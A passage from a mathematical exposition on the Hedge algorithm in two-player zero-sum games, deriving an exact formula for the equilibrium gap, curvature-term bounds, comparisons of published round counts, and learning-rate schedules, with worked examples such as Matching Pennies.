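$$\mathrm{KL}(x_t\,\|\,x_{t+1}) = \ln Z_t - \eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t = \eta_t\,\delta^x_t .$$

If all of a player's actions earn the same payoff in a round, the player's strategy doesn't change and the curvature term for that round is zero. Otherwise the term is positive. The total $\sum_t \eta_t\delta^x_t$ is the sum of the relative entropies of the individual steps, so it can be large even when the strategy cycles back to where it started.

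Hedge also never outperforms the best fixed action when rounds are weighted by their learning rates. The probabilities in round 1 and in round $T+1$ each add up to 1, so at least one row is at least as likely in round $T+1$ as in round 1. For that row, both terms on the right side of the regret identity are non-negative, so the regret is too. Neither player can therefore have negative regret that offsets the other's in the gap.

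### An exact formula for the gap

Both players' maximum regrets add up to $S_T$ times the gap. If both start from the uniform strategy, the regret identity turns this into the gap identity:

$$S_T\,\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T) = \ln\!\big(m \max_i x_{T+1,i}\big) + \ln\!\big(n \max_j y_{T+1,j}\big) + \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\big(\delta^x_t + \delta^y_t\big).$$

If the row player starts from a strategy that isn't uniform, $\max_i \ln(x_{T+1,i}/x_{1,i})$ replaces its logarithm, and the column player's changes in the same way. With uniform starts, the two logarithms depend only on the strategies the players would use in round $T+1$. Each is zero when that strategy is uniform and largest when it is nearly pure, and their sum never exceeds $L = \ln m + \ln n$. The curvature sum never decreases as $T$ grows, and no upper bound on it holds for all $T$.

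In a game with a fully mixed equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, the curvature sum equals the increase in the players' total relative entropy from equilibrium since round 1. By the previous section's calculation, this entropy rises in round $t$ by $\ln Z_t + \ln W_t$, which equals $\eta_t(\delta^x_t + \delta^y_t)$ because the expected payoffs cancel. The outward spiral adds this increase, divided by $S_T$, to the average's error.

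*The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives a similar exact formula for players who handle a changing learning rate differently. Under the update used here, each round's payoffs keep the rate they had when they arrived. Balsubramani's players apply the current rate to all past payoffs, so changing the rate moves their strategies even without new payoffs. The gap for their unweighted averages has an extra "retempering drift" term, which is zero if the rate is constant and never positive if the rate never rises. The two formulas are the same when both players use the same constant rate.

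### Three rounds of Matching Pennies

We can check every part in a short run where the row player starts from $x_1 = (0.6, 0.4)$, the column player starts from the uniform strategy, and $\eta_t = 1$ throughout.

| Round | Row's probability of heads | Row's log-odds | Column's probability of heads | Column's log-odds | $\delta^x_t$ | $\delta^y_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0.4055 | 0.5000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0050 |
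| 2 | 0.6000 | 0.4055 | 0.4502 | −0.2000 | 0.0012 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 0.5759 | 0.3058 | 0.4013 | −0.4000 | 0.0048 | 0.0027 |
| 4 (next) | 0.5271 | 0.1084 | 0.3655 | −0.5517 | | |

In round 1 the column player plays heads and tails with equal probability, so both of the row player's actions earn 0.5 and the row strategy doesn't change. The column player loses 0.6 on heads and 0.4 on tails, so its log-odds of heads fall by 0.2. In round 2 the column player favours tails, and the row player begins to shift toward tails too.

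Averaged over rounds 1 to 3 in the table, the row player plays heads with probability 0.5920 and the column player with probability 0.4505. Against that column strategy, the row player earns 0.4505 on heads and 0.5495 on tails, a difference of −0.0990. Multiplying this by $S_3 = 3$ gives −0.2970, which is the change in the row player's log-odds, $0.1084 - 0.4055$, up to rounding. For the column player, the cost of heads exceeds that of tails by 0.1839, and the change in log-odds is $-3 \times 0.1839 = -0.5517$.

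The gap of the averages is $0.5495 - 0.4080 \approx 0.141$, and the gap identity gives the same value. Tails has gained the most probability for both players, so the logarithms are $\ln(0.4729/0.4) = 0.1675$ for the row player and $\ln(0.6345/0.5) = 0.2383$ for the column player. The curvature terms add 0.0060 and 0.0126, which brings the total to 0.4244, and a third of that is 0.1415. The curvature terms account for about 4% of the error. Their sum, 0.0186, equals the increase in the two players' combined relative entropy from half and half, which rises from 0.0204 to 0.0390.

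Each player's regret per round differs slightly from the player's gain from a best response to the opponent's average strategy. The regrets are 0.0578 for the row player and 0.0836 for the column player, while the gains are 0.0586 and 0.0828. Both pairs add up to the gap. The pairs differ because the row player earned an average of 0.4917 per round during play but would earn 0.4909 if both players used their average strategies.

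### How large the curvature term can be

To turn the gap identity into a guarantee, we need a bound on $\delta_t$ that holds for any strategy and any payoffs between 0 and 1. The lower bound comes from Jensen's inequality, which gave $\ln Z_t \ge \eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t$ and $\ln W_t \ge -\eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t$ in the previous section, so $\delta^x_t \ge 0$ and $\delta^y_t \ge 0$.

The upper side is Hoeffding's lemma, which has a short proof. Write $g_i = (Ay_t)_i$ for the payoffs and define

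$$\psi(s) = \ln \sum_i x_{t,i}\, e^{s g_i}, \qquad\quad x^{(s)}_i = \frac{x_{t,i}\,e^{s g_i}}{\sum_k x_{t,k}\,e^{s g_k}} .$$

As $s$ goes from 0 to $\eta_t$, the strategy $x^{(s)}$ moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$. Differentiating shows that $\psi'(s)$ is the expected payoff under $x^{(s)}$ and that $\psi''(s)$ is the variance of the payoff under $x^{(s)}$. Since $\psi(0) = 0$ and $\psi(\eta_t) = \ln Z_t$, Taylor's theorem gives

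$$\delta^x_t = \frac{\psi(\eta_t)}{\eta_t} - \psi'(0) = \frac{1}{\eta_t}\int_0^{\eta_t} (\eta_t - s)\,\mathrm{Var}_{x^{(s)}}(g)\, ds .$$

A payoff between 0 and 1 satisfies $g^2 \le g$, so if its mean is $\mu$, its variance is at most $\mu - \mu^2 \le 1/4$. The integral of $\eta_t - s$ is $\eta_t^2/2$, and therefore

$$0 \le \delta^x_t \le \frac{\eta_t}{8} .$$

The limit $\eta_t/8$ also holds for $\delta^y_t$, because changing the sign of the payoffs leaves the variance unchanged. Putting these limits into the gap identity, and using $L$ as the limit on the two logarithms, gives the general bound for uniform starts:

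$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) \;\le\; \frac{L + \tfrac14 \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t^2}{S_T} .$$

It holds for any positive learning rates that the players share, including rates they choose during play. Larger rates make $S_T$ grow faster, which shrinks the contribution of $L$, but they also increase the sum of squares. The next two sections discuss how to balance these effects. If the row player starts from a non-uniform strategy, $\ln m$ becomes $\ln(1/\min_i x_{1,i})$, and the column player's term changes in the same way.

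In the three-round example, the bound is $(0.916 + 0.693 + 0.75)/3 \approx 0.786$, while the true gap is 0.141. Most of the difference comes from the logarithms, which total 0.406 but are bounded by 1.609. The rest comes from the curvature sum, which is 0.019 but is bounded by 0.75.

Hoeffding's limit is nevertheless close to the smallest that holds for all payoffs. In the example where the two rows earn 1 and 0, the curvature term was 0.120, slightly below $1/8$. The term comes this close only when the payoffs are as far apart as possible and the player still splits its probability almost evenly between them. In round 1 of the three-round example, the column player's payoffs differ by only 0.2, and the curvature term is 0.005, a twenty-fifth of the limit.

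For small learning rates, the integral is close to $\eta_t/2$ times the variance of the payoffs under the current strategy. Balsubramani describes how to estimate it from this variance and from the range of the payoffs. If the payoffs in a round span a range $r$, the integral is at most $\eta_t r^2/8$. For rates up to 1, it is also at most $(e-2)\eta_t$, about $0.72\,\eta_t$, times the variance. The variance bound can be much smaller when a player puts almost all probability on one action, because the variance is then tiny while the range may be large, but the range bound is smaller when probability is spread evenly over two payoffs.

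### The relative-entropy route

The usual proofs reach a bound of this form without writing down the exact identity. They fix a comparison strategy $p$ for the row player and follow the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(p\|x_t)$ from round to round. In terms of the curvature term, one round changes it by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_t) = -\eta_t\,(p - x_t)^\top A y_t + \eta_t\,\delta^x_t .$$

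If $p$ would have earned more than the player did, the strategy moves toward $p$, except for the correction $\eta_t\delta^x_t$. The relative entropy can't go below zero, so the total amount by which $p$ outperforms the player must stay limited. Summing over rounds gives the regret identity for mixed strategies:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t (p - x_t)^\top A y_t = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_1) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_{T+1}) + \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\,\delta^x_t .$$

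When $p$ puts all its probability on row $i$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|x)$ is $-\ln x_i$, and the exact formula becomes the earlier identity. The usual proofs drop the non-negative term $\mathrm{KL}(p\|x_{T+1})$, and with it the formula's dependence on the final strategy. For the row player in the three-round example, with $p$ always showing tails, dropping this term replaces 0.1675 with $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.916$.

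Freund and Schapire took this route in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*. To estimate $Z_t$, they replaced the exponential by the straight line that meets it at payoffs 0 and 1:

$$e^{\eta g} \le 1 + (e^{\eta} - 1)\,g \qquad \text{for } 0 \le g \le 1 .$$

Averaging this over the player's strategy gives $Z_t \le 1 + (e^{\eta_t}-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the expected payoff. This bound is tight, since it is an equality when all payoffs are 0 or 1. How loose the final bound is depends on how the proof then simplifies the logarithm. If it uses $\ln(1+u) \le u$, the bound on $\delta^x_t$ becomes roughly $\eta_t\mu/2$, which is up to four times Hoeffding's.

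*A dynamic that evolves toward a Nash equilibrium* (Avramopoulos, 2022) generalised Freund and Schapire's lemma by showing that, for fixed $p$ and $x_t$, the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(p\|x_{t+1})$ is a convex function of the learning rate $s$ used in the update. The relative entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\|x_t) + \psi(s) - s\,p^\top g$. It is convex because $\psi(s)$ is the only term that is nonlinear in $s$, and its second derivative is a variance, which is nonnegative.

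A convex function lies above its tangent at any point. The tangent at rate zero gives Avramopoulos's lower bound,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_{t+1}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_t) - \eta_t\,(p - x_t)^\top A y_t ,$$

which is equivalent to $\delta^x_t \ge 0$. The upper bound uses the other end of the interval. Between rate 0 and rate $\eta_t$, a convex function rises on average no faster than it does at $\eta_t$, where the slope here is $(x_{t+1} - p)^\top A y_t$. In terms of the curvature term,

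$$\delta^x_t \le (x_{t+1} - x_t)^\top A y_t .$$

The right side is what the row player would gain by using the next strategy against the opponent's current one. Avramopoulos then estimated that gain using Freund and Schapire's straight line, and arrived at

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_t) - \eta_t\,(p-x_t)^\top A y_t + \eta_t\,(e^{\eta_t} - 1).$$

So $e^{\eta_t} - 1$ replaces $\eta_t/8$ as the bound on $\delta^x_t$. The table compares both with the curvature term's largest possible value for payoffs between 0 and 1.

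| Learning rate $\eta$ | Largest possible $\delta_t$ | Hoeffding: $\eta/8$ | Avramopoulos: $e^\eta - 1$ | Ratio of the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.01005 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.1052 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0.1233 | 0.125 | 1.718 | 13.7 |

For small learning rates, the factor of eight is the product of a factor of two and a factor of four. The factor of two arises because the slope at the end of the interval is about $\eta_t$ times the variance of the payoffs, while the curvature term is about half that. The factor of four arises because the estimate of the gain uses the average squared payoff, which can be as large as 1, while the variance is at most 1/4. As a result, the limit doesn't shrink when payoffs are nearly equal. In round 1 of the three-round example, the row player's actions both earn 0.5, so the curvature term is zero, but the limit is still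 1.718. This looseness does no harm in Avramopoulos's paper, where the learning rate tends to zero and the proofs need only an error term that vanishes with it. It would matter to anyone who used the formula to choose the number of rounds.

The paper also contains a one-sided inequality about logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{S_T}\ln\frac{x_{T+1,i}}{x_{1,i}} \le (A\bar y_T)_i - \frac{1}{S_T}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t .$$

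Dropping the curvature sum from the regret identity turns the equality into this inequality. Avramopoulos proved it twice, once by adding up the lower entropy bounds with $p$ concentrated on row $i$, and once by taking the logarithm of the update and applying Jensen's inequality. Regret bounds limit how much better an action can have done than the player, while this inequality limits how much probability an action that has done worse can keep. If row $i$ has earned $c$ less per unit of weight than the player did, its probability in round $T+1$ is at most $x_{1,i}\,e^{-cS_T}$.

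In the three-round example, always showing heads would have earned the row player 0.1236 less in total than the actual play. The logarithm of the factor by which the probability of heads changed is −0.1296, slightly lower than −0.1236, as the inequality requires. The difference of 0.0060 is the row player's curvature sum. Avramopoulos used the inequality to prove that the probability of actions that lag behind in the limit goes to zero, in an argument about symmetric games that need not be zero-sum.

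### The continuous-time version

The method of taking logarithms and averaging over time is older than Hedge and comes from mathematical biology. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, studied models of animal contests, in which a population contains several types of behaviour. They let the share of each type grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, which is the replicator dynamic. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $B$ is the payoff matrix, then the derivative of $\ln x_i$ is $(Bx)_i - x^\top B x$. Integrating from time 0 to time $T$ gives

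$$\ln x_i(T) - \ln x_i(0) = T\,(B\bar x_T)_i - \int_0^T x^\top B x \, dt ,$$

where $\bar x_T$ is the average of the shares over that time. Suppose all shares stay above some positive level. The left side then remains bounded, so after division by $T$ it tends to zero. In the limit every type earns the same against the average population, and if only one population with all types present has this property, the time average converges to it.

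The paper points out that even an unstable equilibrium, which the population moves away from, "can be of physical relevance, as a time-average". Its example is the hypercycle, a ring of self-replicating types in which each type benefits from the one before it. With enough types the equilibrium is unstable, but no type comes close to dying out, so the averages still converge. The paper deals with one population whose members play against each other. A second part of the series covers contests between different populations and uses the same kind of equation to compute minimax strategies in zero-sum games.

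The biologists' formula lacks the curvature term of the regret identity because it describes the limit of small step sizes. If a Hedge player uses a constant rate $\eta$ for $T/\eta$ rounds, the total weight is $T$ and the curvature sum is at most $(T/\eta)\cdot\eta^2/8 = \eta T/8$, which vanishes as $\eta$ tends to zero. Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou proved that Hedge is a consistent and convergent numerical method for the replicator dynamic, meaning that the error of a single step shrinks fast enough for the whole path to approach the continuous one.

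Without curvature terms, a player who starts from the uniform strategy has total regret of at most $\ln m$ at any time, so the average regret at time $T$ is at most $(\ln m)/T$. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) proves that the replicator dynamic has average regret of order $1/t$ whatever the other players do, including in networks of players and in games that change with the players' behaviour. When two players in a zero-sum game both follow the dynamic from uniform starts, the gap of their average strategies at time $T$ is at most $L/T$. The term $\frac14\sum_t\eta_t^2$ in the bound for Hedge therefore accounts for moving in finite steps.

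Schuster and colleagues' argument does not apply to Hedge without changes. With a constant learning rate and a fully mixed equilibrium, the strategies approach the boundary, so the logarithms of some probabilities have no lower limit. The gap identity avoids this problem because the only bound it needs on the probabilities is that none exceeds 1. However, it requires a zero-sum game, so that one player's earnings cancel the other's losses.

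Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, also needed no lower limit, in a version with random shocks to each type's growth. They took the difference between the logarithms of two shares, as in the pairwise identity, and considered paths whose time average converges. If the limit gives type $i$ a positive share, then $x_i$ is above half that share at arbitrarily late times. At those times $\ln x_i$ divided by the elapsed time is close to zero, while for any other type the same quantity is at most zero. Type $i$ must therefore earn at least as much against the average as any other type, so the average is an equilibrium.

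However, the equilibrium is that of a modified game, in which each type's payoffs are lower by half the variance of its shocks. Like the curvature term, this correction exists because the logarithm is concave. In Hedge, the curvature term is the learning rate times half the variance of the payoffs across actions, and it vanishes as the steps become smaller. Hofbauer and Imhof's correction remains in continuous time because the shocks never become small.

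## How does the error fall with the number of rounds at a constant learning rate?

The general bound on the gap, $(L + \tfrac14\sum_t \eta_t^2)/S_T$, becomes simpler when both players keep the same learning rate $\eta$ throughout. Then $S_T = \eta T$ and the squares add up to $\eta^2 T$, so for uniform starts

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) \;\le\; \frac{L}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{4},$$

where $\bar x_T$ and $\bar y_T$ are now the plain means of the iterates.

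The start-up term, $L/(\eta T)$, comes from the players starting without any knowledge of the actions. Arora and colleagues explain that such a player starts by spreading probability evenly over the actions, then concentrates it as evidence comes in. The two players together lose at most $L/\eta$ from this uniform start, however long the game lasts, so the resulting loss per round shrinks as $1/T$. A larger learning rate shortens the start-up because the log-ratios move faster.

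The overreaction term, $\eta/4$, comes from the curvature terms. After each round, each player shifts toward whatever would have done well in it, although the opponent is about to shift too. Each player can lose up to $\eta/8$ per round this way, and because the loss recurs, playing longer doesn't shrink the term.

The table gives the bound for a game with 10 actions per player, where $L = 2\ln 10 \approx 4.605$. The last column uses the best learning rate for each $T$, which we derive next.

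| Rounds | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.1$ | Best rate for this $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.608 | 0.486 | 0.215 |
| 1,000 | 0.463 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

The entry of 4.608 is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. At a rate of 0.01, the players have barely left the uniform strategy after 100 rounds. At a rate of 0.1, the bound falls quickly but never goes below 0.025. The true gap may well keep falling. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) recounts that gradient descent, another learning rule, has regret of order $\sqrt T$ at a constant step size in 2-by-2 games with a unique fully mixed equilibrium. A later section examines whether the gap for Hedge has a real floor.

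### The best rate for a known number of rounds

The product of the two terms is $L/(4T)$, whatever the rate. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best rate solves $L/(\eta T) = \eta/4$:

$$\eta = 2\sqrt{\frac{L}{T}}, \qquad\quad \mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) \le \sqrt{\frac{L}{T}} .$$

For the 10-by-10 game and 10,000 rounds, the best rate is about 0.043, and each term contributes about 0.011.

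Turned around, the formula gives the number of rounds that guarantees a gap of $\varepsilon$:

$$T = \frac{L}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \eta = 2\varepsilon .$$

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The number of rounds grows much more slowly with the number of actions. A gap of 0.01 takes about 46,000 rounds with 10 actions per player and about 138,000 with 1,000. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) attributes this order of growth, $\log(m+n)/\varepsilon^2$, to independent work by the economists Fudenberg and Levine in 1995 and by Freund and Schapire in 1999.

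A moderate error in the learning rate raises the bound only a little. If the rate is $c$ times the best one, the bound grows by a factor of $(c + 1/c)/2$. For example, planning for four times as many rounds as are actually played gives half the best rate, which raises the bound by 25%. A rate ten times too large or too small makes the bound about five times as large.

When one player has many more actions than the other, using a separate constant rate for each player lowers the bound slightly. Both players still weight all rounds equally, so their regrets combine as before. With rates of $\sqrt{8(\ln m)/T}$ for the row player and $\sqrt{8(\ln n)/T}$ for the column player, the bound is $(\sqrt{\ln m} + \sqrt{\ln n})/\sqrt{2T}$. This is about 11% lower than $\sqrt{L/T}$ with 2 rows and 1,000 columns, and equal to it when both players have the same number of actions.

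### When nobody knows how long play will last

The best learning rate depends on the number of rounds $T$. Players who don't know $T$ can start with a small guess, then double the guess and restart each time play outlasts it. Daskalakis calls this the "doubling trick".

Let the phases last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of a phase of length $N$, both players return to the uniform strategy and set $\eta = 2\sqrt{L/N}$. The gap bound for that phase alone is $\sqrt{L/N}$, so the two players' regrets over the phase sum to at most $\sqrt{LN}$. No fixed action can beat the players over the whole run by more than the sum of what the best actions gain in the separate phases, so the regrets of the phases can simply be added. If $K$ is the length of the last completed phase, the total is at most

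$$\sqrt{L}\,\big(1 + \sqrt2 + \sqrt4 + \dots + \sqrt{K}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{LT}}{\sqrt2 - 1} \;\approx\; 2.41\sqrt{LT} .$$

At the end of each phase, the average over all rounds therefore has a gap of at most 2.41 times the bound for a known $T$. The factor is largest just after a restart, at about 2.9, because the bound then includes the new phase's start-up term but the players have not yet benefited from its smaller rate. After 10,000 rounds of the 10-by-10 game, the bound is about 0.058, compared with 0.021 for players who knew $T$ and 0.030 for a fixed rate of 0.1. After 100,000 rounds, doubling guarantees a gap of less than 0.020, while the bound for the fixed rate stays at about 0.025.

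Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, quote a guarantee for multiplicative weights that holds for every $T$ at once. When payoffs span a range of 1, a player's average regret is at most $\sqrt{(\ln n)/T}/(\sqrt2-1)$. This is 3.41 times the corresponding bound for known $T$, $\sqrt{(\ln n)/(2T)}$. The doubling argument gives the same factor if the regret bound for an unfinished phase is counted in full.

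Someone who only wants a good strategy at the end can get a better bound by averaging over only the last completed phase. If that phase has $N$ rounds, the gap is at most $\sqrt{L/N}$. $N$ is always more than a quarter of the rounds played so far, and the bound is between 1.4 and 2 times the bound for a known $T$. In the example, the last completed phase has 4,096 rounds and the bound is 0.034 instead of 0.058. Players who care about what they earned along the way can't discard their early losses.

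Daskalakis's notes add that lowering the rate a little in every round does slightly better than doubling, which the next section takes up.

### Why published round counts differ

Published round counts for the same task vary by a factor of about eight. A symmetric zero-sum game, such as Rock, Paper, Scissors, is the same for both players. If both start from the uniform strategy, their strategies stay identical, and each earns 1/2 in every round when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the published counts, $\varepsilon$ is the amount one player could gain by deviating, which is half the gap in a symmetric game.

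Halving the constant-rate bound gives a bound of $(\ln n)/(\eta T) + \eta/8$ on this one-player error, where $n$ is the number of actions. At the best rate, $4\varepsilon$, the bound falls to $\varepsilon$ after $(\ln n)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. With $n = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 116 rounds at a rate of 0.4. Bringing the bound on the gap itself down to 0.1 takes 461 rounds.

| Source of the bound | Rounds for error $\varepsilon$ | $n=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
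|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* | $\frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)$ | 967 |
| Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou | $\ln n \,\big/ \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\ln(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2})\right)$ | 943 |
| Daskalakis | $4(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ | 922 |
| Freund and Schapire, 1996 | smallest $T$ with $\sqrt{2(\ln n)/T} + (\ln n)/T \le \varepsilon$ | 506 |
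| Hoeffding's lemma | $(\ln n)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ | 116 |

The formula in the top row follows from Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou's comparison of their count with the 1999 one. They present theirs as a slight improvement, since $\ln(1+\varepsilon/2)$ is a little larger than $(\varepsilon/2)/(1+\varepsilon/2)$.

The differences come almost entirely from how each proof bounds the curvature term. If the bound is $c\eta$, the one-player error is at most $(\ln n)/(\eta T) + c\eta$. At the best learning rate this equals $2\sqrt{c(\ln n)/T}$, so $4c(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$. This number is proportional to $c$. Of the bounds in the previous section, Hoeffding's has $c = 1/8$, Freund and Schapire's has about $1/2$, and $e^\eta - 1$, which Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou use, has about 1.

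A looser limit also leads to a smaller learning rate. Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou set $\eta = \ln(1+\varepsilon/2)$, about 0.049 in the example, which is an eighth of the rate that Hoeffding's lemma suggests. Applying Hoeffding's limit at their rate reduces the number of rounds from 943 to 503. Reducing it further to 116 requires running the algorithm at the larger rate.

### A best-responding opponent

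Suppose now that only the row player uses Hedge and the column player best-responds to each $x_t$, as in Freund and Schapire's proof of the minimax theorem. The column player's regret is then never positive, so the gap is at most the row player's average regret:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}} \qquad \text{at } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{T}} .$$

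*Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (Guo, Mu and Yang, 2024) proves this bound for games with $n$ actions per player. In the 10-by-10 game, the bound is 0.011 after 10,000 rounds. This is half the bound for self-play, so guaranteeing a given gap takes a quarter as many rounds. Arora and colleagues prescribe $4(\ln m)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for the same arrangement, eight times as many as this bound requires, because they use a looser limit on the curvature.

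The bound does not depend on the number of columns. *Subgame Optimal and Prior-Independent Online Algorithms* (2024) uses this in a game where one player has infinitely many strategies. The player with finitely many strategies follows a no-regret rule, and a procedure that finds best responses chooses the other player's strategies.

The row player earns at most the value $v$ in each round, because the column player best-responds. The row player's average payoff over the run is at least $v$ minus the bound. The payoff in its best round is at least this average, so the strategy from that round guarantees at least $v$ minus the bound against any opponent. Arora and colleagues point out that one can therefore use this single strategy instead of averaging the Hedge iterates. The column player still needs the average, because each individual reply is a pure strategy.

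Arora and colleagues' bound also has an advantage over Hoeffding's when the Hedge player is the one incurring losses and the game's value $v$ is small. With an update parameter $\epsilon$ as the learning rate, the Hedge player's average loss is at most $(1+\epsilon)v + (\ln n)/(\epsilon T)$. The term for overreacting is therefore $\epsilon v$ per round, instead of a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. The best choice of $\epsilon$ gives an error of $2\sqrt{v(\ln n)/T}$. If $v = 0.02$ and there are 10 actions, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 1,840 rounds, compared with about 11,500 under the Hoeffding form. However, choosing $\epsilon$ this way requires a rough idea of $v$ beforehand.

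A small game shows what each side gets in practice. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, let the Hedge player choose a row and pay the opponent the amount in the table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 |
| Down | −1 | 3 |

The game's value is 0.6, and in equilibrium the Hedge player chooses Up with probability 0.8 and the opponent chooses Left with probability 0.6. Over 700 rounds at a learning rate of about 0.089, play soon settles into a five-round cycle in which the opponent chooses Left three times and Right twice. The opponent averages 0.642 per round, 0.042 above the value. The Hedge player's log-ratio returns to the same point after every cycle, so by the regret identity the excess consists entirely of curvature terms. These terms are the Hedge player's loss from overreacting, and they persist for as long as the rate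 stays the same.

Over a cycle, the opponent's average is exactly the equilibrium strategy, and the Hedge player's average chooses Up with probability 0.805. These averages have a gap of only 0.010, much smaller than the 0.042. The difference comes from the opponent's regret, which is −0.032 per round because the better fixed column would have earned only 0.610 against the Hedge player's average strategy. One player's regret can't offset the other's in this way in self-play, because a Hedge player's regret is never negative.

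Guo and colleagues prove that such cycles also arise in larger games if the payoffs are rational, the game has a unique equilibrium that is fully mixed, the learning rate is small enough and the payoff table meets a technical condition. Against a best-responding opponent, the relative entropy from the equilibrium strategy to the Hedge player's current strategy falls in every round in which the current strategy's guaranteed payoff is more than $\eta/8$ below the game's value. Because the equilibrium is fully mixed, this keeps the Hedge player's probabilities away from zero, which bounds the accumulated payoff differences between actions. The opponent plays only pure strategies, so these differences are sums of terms from a finite set of rational numbers, and only finitely many such sums lie within the bounds. The Hedge player's strategy must therefore recur, and since each strategy determines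 the next, play repeats from then on.

The log-ratios don't change over a cycle, so by the pairwise identity all the Hedge player's actions do equally well against the opponent's average. The opponent's average is therefore an exact equilibrium strategy, whereas self-play normally yields only an approximation after a finite number of rounds. In a 3-by-3 game with the learning rate set for 500,000 rounds, Guo and colleagues' procedure found one player's exact equilibrium strategy after about 420 rounds and, with the roles swapped, the other's after about 80. When they replaced one payoff with $\sqrt2$, play no longer cycled, but the gap of the averages still fell faster and more smoothly than in self-play.

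An opponent can earn more from a Hedge player over many rounds by planning ahead than by best-responding in each round. Guo and Mu show that in 2-by-2 games, choosing Left and then Right leaves the Hedge player with the same strategy as choosing Right and then Left, but the two orders can earn different amounts. Apart from a short stretch at the end, the most profitable sequence is periodic, with the same period as the best-response cycle. The regret bound holds against every opponent, so with payoffs between 0 and 1, even one who plans ahead can't gain more than $(\ln m)/(\eta T) + \eta/8$ per round beyond the value of the game.

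## What happens when the learning rate changes over time, and which weights should the average use?

At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the bound on the gap never falls below $\eta/4$, and the doubling trick avoids this floor only by repeatedly resetting both players to the uniform strategy. Players can instead lower the rate a little in every round. A suitably chosen average then keeps converging under a wide range of schedules, but under the Hedge update used so far, an average that counts every round equally can lose its guarantee.

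### Which schedules work

The general bound for uniform starts has two parts:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) \;\le\; \frac{L}{S_T} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t^2}{S_T} .$$

Both parts vanish if $\eta_t$ tends to zero while the sum $S_T$ grows without limit. This is immediate for $L/S_T$. The other fraction is an average of the learning rates, with each rate weighted by itself. For any small $\varepsilon$, all rates are below $\varepsilon$ after some round. The later rounds add at most $\varepsilon S_T$ to the sum of squares, and the earlier rounds add a fixed amount that becomes negligible relative to $S_T$. Avramopoulos reaches the same conclusion through the Stolz–Cesàro theorem. By this theorem, if the denominators rise to infinity, the ratio of two running sums has the same limit as the ratio of their latest terms, which here is $\eta_t^2/\eta_t = \eta_t$. The convergence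 theorem in that paper, which also covers games that are not zero-sum, requires roughly that the squares of the rates have a finite sum. Zero-sum games don't need this, so a schedule such as $1/\sqrt t$ is allowed.

The sum of the rates must be infinite. Suppose one row always earns 1, the other always earns 0, and $\eta_t = 1/t^2$. These rates add up to $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$, so from a uniform start the log-ratio of the two rows' probabilities never exceeds 1.645. The row that earns 0 always keeps a probability of at least 16%, and the gap stays above 0.16.

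For schedules of the form $\eta_t = c\,t^{-a}$, the speed follows from the growth of the two sums.

| Exponent $a$ | $S_T$ grows like | $\sum_t \eta_t^2$ grows like | Bound on the gap falls like |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1/2 | $T^{1-a}$ | $T^{1-2a}$ | $T^{-a}$ |
| 1/2 | $\sqrt T$ | $\ln T$ | $(\ln T)/\sqrt T$ |
| between 1/2 and 1 | $T^{1-a}$ | stays bounded | $T^{-(1-a)}$ |
| 1 | $\ln T$ | stays bounded | $1/\ln T$ |

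When the decay exponent is below 1/2, the learning rates stay large for too long, and the players' overreaction to each round dominates the bound. When it is above 1/2, the rates fall so fast that the players take a very long time to leave the uniform strategy. The next table gives numbers for a game with 10 actions per player and $c = 1$.

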